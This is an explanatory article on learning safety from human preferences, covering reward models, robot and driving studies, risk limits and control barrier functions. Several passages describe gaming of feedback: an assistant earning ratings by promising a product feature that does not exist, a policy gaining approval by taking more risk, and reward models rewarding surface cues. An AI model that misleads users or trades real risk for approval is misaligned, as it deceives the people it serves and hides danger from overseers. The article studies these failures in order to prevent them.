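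In a test using feedback from real people, simulated cars crossed an intersection or made a U-turn. People judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on one general preference and 63% for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to driving. If each method had 60 runs, as the description suggests, the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 22-point gap probably isn't.

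The people who judged these runs didn't know which method had produced them, but they judged by eye, so the test measured perceived safety. Gong and colleagues also ran simulations with a known cost for each unsafe act. In one group of tasks, PreSa's average cost was 0.29 times the allowed amount, against 1.71 for the Safe RLHF variant, but PreSa earned about half as much reward. The safety labels in these simulations came from the true costs, so the result shows what the method can do when the labels are right.

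One answer can influence another even when the questions are separate. Someone who has just praised a car's smooth turn may be more inclined to call the car safe. To limit this, Gong and colleagues collected one kind of answer at a time and shuffled the clips in between.

### Asking for the reason

A developer can also ask why an observer preferred a clip, and give the preference more weight if the reason was safety. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, using a simulated racing car that was supposed to stay off the grass.

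The observer first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically, and the reward model is trained to give it a 100% chance of winning. If both are safe, the observer picks a favorite, and the reward model is trained to give that clip only a 75% chance. If both are unsafe, the pair counts as a tie.

During training, each pair pulls on the reward model in proportion to the gap between its target and the current prediction. If the reward model starts at 50%, a safety answer pulls with a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary preference with 0.25. The ordinary preference stops pulling once the favorite leads by 1.1 units, which corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, while a safety answer keeps widening the lead.

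Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritize safe behavior over other goals. The proof shows only that safety answers have more influence when the reward model is uncertain. It doesn't show that every safe clip will outscore every unsafe one, or set an upper bound on how often the trained car leaves the road.

Results in an earlier version of the work, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, show why the difference matters. The theorem requires only that safety answers have a higher target than ordinary preferences, and the last two rows both meet that condition.

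| Target for ordinary preferences | Target for safety answers | Time on grass or curb | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 2,423 |
| 75% | 100% | 0.0% | 2,097 |
| 60% | 90% | 13.1% | 1,272 |

With targets of 75% and 100%, the car almost never left the road, but its driving score fell by about 13%. With targets of 60% and 90%, it spent twice as long off the road as with equal targets. Weaker targets probably made everything the reward model learned less precise, including what it learned about safety.

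Collecting the reasons added about half a second to each comparison, which took almost eight seconds. The observer never had to watch a real crash, because the clips came from a simulator that had learned from past recordings. A person drove in the simulator for about five minutes and went off the road on purpose.

The method is most vulnerable to mistakes about danger. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car still stayed almost entirely on the road. But the method failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Observers who find a smooth robot reassuring could easily exceed that rate, and their mistakes would all favor smooth motion.

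Giving reasons also doesn't guarantee that the reward model learns the right feature. The car still drove adequately when the researchers changed the color of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. The reward model had probably learned to reward gray and penalize green.

### Why better questions don't reveal hidden hazards

Both methods fail if the observer never notices the danger. Someone who doesn't know that whole blueberries can choke a one-year-old will label the handover safe and give no safety reason against it.

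A separate safety limit can make the outcome worse than a single mixed score would. Suppose the developer of the two invented supply robots allows at most one collision in 2,000 trips. Jerky Robot B meets this limit and smooth Robot C doesn't, but observers believe the opposite. A cost model trained on their answers would reject B and approve C. Under a single mixed score, B might have made up for its bad reputation by doing the job well.

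### Showing the observer more

If observers lack a fact, the obvious remedy is to give it to them. The white lines did this for the robot hand. For a robot arm, the developer could add a second camera or print the stopping distance on the screen. Someone rating a chatbot's answer about a long document needs the relevant passage, and so does the reward model.

An expert's path can also serve as a reference, as in FluidTest, and makes it easier to spot a danger that a planner has added. It doesn't help reveal a danger that both paths share, so the reference has to be good.

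Some facts don't exist yet when the observer gives feedback. *RLHS*, the 2025 work on the simulated shop, handles this by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. A customer who learns that the product lacks the promised feature will no longer reward the assistant for promising it. In a study with people, assistants trained on this hindsight feedback helped users reach their goals better than those trained on immediate ratings. The goals concerned purchases and similar choices, not physical safety.

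Hindsight is much less useful when accidents are rare. If observers compare one trip by Robot B with one by Robot C and learn how both ended, only about 11 pairs in 10,000 will include a collision. In the rest, both trips end well and C still looks smoother. A lucky ending may also make a dangerous maneuver look acceptable, as may have happened with Waymo's raters.

When harm is rare, it is better to show observers what could have happened. The developer can simulate each robot's approach 10,000 times, with people stepping out at different moments, and tell observers that C hit someone ten times and B once. This works only if the simulator includes the right hazards. If nobody steps out from behind the corner in the simulation, C will look perfectly safe.

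### Correcting for what observers believe

Sometimes a developer can't show observers the facts they lack but knows what they wrongly believe. For these cases, Lang and Forré propose modeling those beliefs and using the model to interpret the observers' feedback.

For example, observers' choices between robots B and C show that C leads by 1.8 units in believed return. The developer also knows that observers believe B collides once in 500 trips and C once in 5,000, a difference of 0.0018 collisions per trip. Dividing 1.8 by 0.0018 shows that observers treat a collision as 1,000 units of harm. Applying this value to the true collision rates gives returns of −0.1 for B and −1 for C, so B ranks higher even though observers preferred C.

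If the developer assumed, as in standard training, that observers knew the true rates, the same arithmetic would give a harm of −2,000 units, which would imply that observers like collisions.

The correction doesn't need a perfect belief model. If the developer thought observers believed B collided once in 1,000 trips, the correction would estimate the harm of a collision at 2,250 units. B would still win, but a robot trained with that value might give up too much speed to avoid collisions.

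Finding out what observers believe is the hard part, because beliefs differ from person to person and change as people watch the robot. Asking observers helps, but they often can't put a number on a collision rate. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained AI models to help build the belief model. That belief model would then need its own test. The developer also needs the true collision rates, so this remedy can't replace measuring risk. As in the example of the hidden error messages, the choices may not contain the information the developer needs.

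### Adding cases where appearance and risk disagree

Better observers don't help if smooth motion and safety always occur together in the training data, so the developer has to add cases where one occurs without the other.

Suppose a clip's score is the sum of a bonus for smoothness and a bonus for safety. If smooth, safe clips beat jerky, risky ones 95% of the time, the two bonuses add up to about 2.9 units, but the data would fit equally well if all 2.9 units were for smoothness. If we also compare jerky, safe clips with smooth, risky ones, and the safe clip wins 88% of the time, the safety bonus must be 2 units larger than the smoothness bonus. Safety is then worth about 2.5 units and smoothness about 0.5.

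*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to automated driving by looking for paths that closely resemble what a human driver did but are unsafe. A path might follow the human's almost exactly and still drift into the next lane. Ordinary imitation barely penalizes such a path because it is so close to the human's.

The planner first learns from a mixture of human driving and safety rules. It then proposes 1,024 paths for each scene, and a simulator scores them. The highest-scoring path becomes the preferred example, and the rejected example is the path closest to the human driver's among those scoring below 0.3 out of 1. Training makes the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one.

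| Pairs used in the last stage of training | Overall score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Best path against worst path | 89.3 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Best path against risky path closest to the human's | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 |

The risky lookalikes helped mostly by keeping the car on the road. Ordinary pairs had already produced nearly all of the improvement in avoiding collisions.

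No observer rated how safe these paths looked. Resemblance to human driving is only a stand-in for that, and the simulator's rules decide what counts as risky:

Score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Multiplying by the collision score is a good choice because a path that scores zero for collisions gets zero overall, however comfortable it is. But the time-to-collision check, which covers near misses, is only one of the terms added inside the brackets. A path that fails it completely can still score 7/12, or 0.58, with full marks for everything else. That is above 0.3, so training would never use this path as a risky example. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't capture every danger and that its quality depends on the simulator.

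A developer who collects such cases should include both kinds of disagreement. If the new data contain many smooth, risky robots and no jerky, safe ones, the reward model may simply learn to penalize smoothness.

For text, the matching examples are harmful answers that open with an apology and safe answers that don't refuse. The audit of refusal labels found that training sets can contain none of the first kind. Safe answers should also vary in tone and length, so that no single style identifies them.

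### Setting a limit that preferences can't override

In all of the remedies so far, the policy still learns safety from examples. A developer can instead measure the risk of each option, rule out those above a limit, and use preferences only to choose among the rest.

Setting a limit on risk differs from subtracting a penalty for it, as four invented robot policies show. The limit is two collisions per 10,000 trips. The weighted sum is the preference score minus half a point for each collision per 10,000 trips.

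| Policy | Collisions per 10,000 trips | Preference score | Weighted sum | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and jerky | 0.5 | 4 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Slow and smooth | 1.5 | 6 | **5.25** | **Yes, and preferred** |
| Fast and smooth | 6 | 9 | **6 (highest)** | No |
| Very fast and smooth | 12 | 9.5 | 3.5 | No |

The fast, smooth policy scores highest on the weighted sum, but it has four times as many collisions as the policy chosen under the limit. If the penalty were doubled, the slow, smooth policy would win by 4.5 to 3. But if the developer then added a friendly light that raised the fast robot's preference score by 2 points, the fast policy would win again, by 5 to 4.5, with as many collisions as before. The limit would still exclude the fast policy, however high its preference score.

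Under a limit, differences in risk among the allowed policies don't count, so the policy selected in the table has three times as many collisions as the safest one. The developer can correct this by setting a stricter limit or by still giving some credit for lower risk below it. The developer also needs enough data to show that a policy meets the limit. By the rule of three used earlier, showing that a policy has at most two collisions per 10,000 trips takes about 15,000 trips without a collision.

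#### Enforcing the limit at every moment

Engineers also enforce limits on physical quantities from moment to moment, because a robot can't wait for 15,000 trips before deciding whether to slow down. One tool is a control barrier function, whose value is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A filter checks each command and changes any that would make this value fall too quickly.

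In a simple version, the number is the robot's distance from a person minus a minimum of 0.5 meters. The filter might cap the robot's approach speed at that many meters per second. At 1.5 meters, the robot can approach at up to 1 meter per second. At 0.7 meters, it must slow to 0.2 meters per second, and at 0.5 meters, it must stop approaching. People's preferences can shape the rest of its motion.

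Real robots misjudge distances, and their motors don't follow commands perfectly. If a camera can be wrong by 0.2 meters, a person who seems to be 0.7 meters away may be only 0.5 meters away, so the robot should already have stopped. Allowing for the worst case in every part of the system can make the robot so cautious that it's hardly useful. Engineers then often reduce the allowances by hand and lose the mathematical guarantee.

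In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022) use feedback from users to set the allowances for a four-legged robot. Users compare runs with different settings and label each run safe or unsafe. The program then looks for the settings users like best, mainly among those they are likely to call safe.

This combines a physical filter with preferences, but it lets preferences weaken the filter. The guarantee against measurement errors holds only if the allowances meet a minimum that depends on the largest possible error. Users who find the robot timid could push the allowances below that minimum. Cosner and colleagues accept some of this risk because they treat runs labeled "unsafe" as undesirable, not catastrophic. Where a failure could injure someone, a developer should fix the minimum first and let users choose only among settings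 above it.

#### Limiting the wrong quantity

A hard limit can do harm if it applies to comfort instead of risk. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars that couldn't accelerate, brake or turn more abruptly than a chosen comfort limit, then tested them on 10,000 traffic scenes.

| Comfort limit | Cars that reached their goal | Cars that collided |
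|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| As abrupt as aggressive human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% |
| Comfortable for a seated passenger | 92.7% | 2.27% |

The comparison with unlimited cars is somewhat unfair because those cars avoided collisions with sudden maneuvers that Rothenhäusler and colleagues say no passenger would accept, some involving changes of acceleration far beyond the human range. But both limited versions had to drive within human bounds, and the more comfortable one still collided 38% more often than the other. A ban on sharp braking also rules it out when a child is in the car's path.

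A limit based on people's reports of how safe they feel would have the same problem. It would block the jerky braking that alarms people but allow the smooth approach to a blind corner. People's feelings can still guide how the robot moves within a limit on measured risk.

For text, a developer can set the limit by running tests or checking the content. A coding assistant's answer, for example, would have to pass the tests before anyone compared its style with that of another answer. But tests are a poorer limit than a physical margin, because code can pass them and still contain a silent defect.

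### When ordinary preferences may be enough

All of this takes time and money, and some researchers think ordinary preferences already contain much of the safety information a developer needs. People want different things from a robot, but nearly all of them dislike seeing it crash. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, show how to infer that shared dislike without asking people about safety.

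They prove that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank every safe clip above every unsafe one if all users do the same. This requires the harm of a single unsafe step to outweigh any possible difference in taste between two clips. If a clip has 50 steps and taste can add or subtract up to 1 unit at each, two clips can differ by up to 100 units on taste alone. One unsafe step must then lower a clip's value by more than 100 units for every user.

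Such a reward model also learns the tastes of whoever supplied the most comparisons. If most users like slow robots, the model will penalize speed even when a robot's next job requires it. Lin and Brown avoid this by learning a set of skills instead, each matching behavior that some group of users likes. A second program then combines these skills to do a new job. Since every group dislikes unsafe behavior, all the skills should be safe.

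The feedback never mentioned safety, but in six simulated tasks, robots trained this way committed on average only 2% or 3% as many safety violations as robots trained on the job alone, depending on the version. They also earned about 92% as much reward as robots trained with a method given the true safety rules. Adding the learned reward to the reward for the job instead left 5% of the violations and earned 82% as much reward.

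But the users were simulated too. Their preferences came from a formula that included the true safety penalty, so their answers accounted for every hazard. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the answers at random, safety got worse while performance on the job hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only job performance would have missed the decline.

The method therefore assumes that everyone recognizes the danger and cares about it more than anything else in the clip. That may be reasonable for a robot that drives into walls in plain view, but it fails for the blind corner, where observers agree with each other and are all wrong. Before relying on ordinary preferences, a developer can check the assumption with risk pairs in which the more dangerous clip also looks better. If observers still nearly always choose the safer clip, separate questions may add little.

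### Matching the remedy to the cause

Developers can combine these remedies. A hard limit on measured risk is worth having whenever a failure could injure someone, and the choice among the other remedies depends on what the tests found. Each remedy also needs to be tested on cases that were not used in training.

| What went wrong | Remedy | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| One answer mixed safety with style | Ask about the task and safety separately | Adding a cue no longer changes the safety score when the risk is equal |
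| Observers noticed the danger but the reward model gave it too little weight | Ask for reasons and give safety reasons more weight | The safer clip wins even when the riskier one has the cue |
| Observers lacked facts | Show hidden information, an expert reference or simulated consequences | Observers' verdicts agree with collision records or executed tests |
| Observers had wrong beliefs that the developer knew but couldn't correct | Model the beliefs when training the reward model | The corrected reward ranks policies of known risk in the right order |
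| The cue and safety always went together in the data | Add smooth, risky cases and jerky, safe ones | The reward model ranks new cases of both kinds correctly |
| The policy gained approval by taking more risk | Enforce a limit on measured risk | Measured risk stays below the limit after further preference training |
| People stopped checking a reassuring system | Change the cue so that it shows where the danger is | People miss fewer planned failures, and total risk falls |
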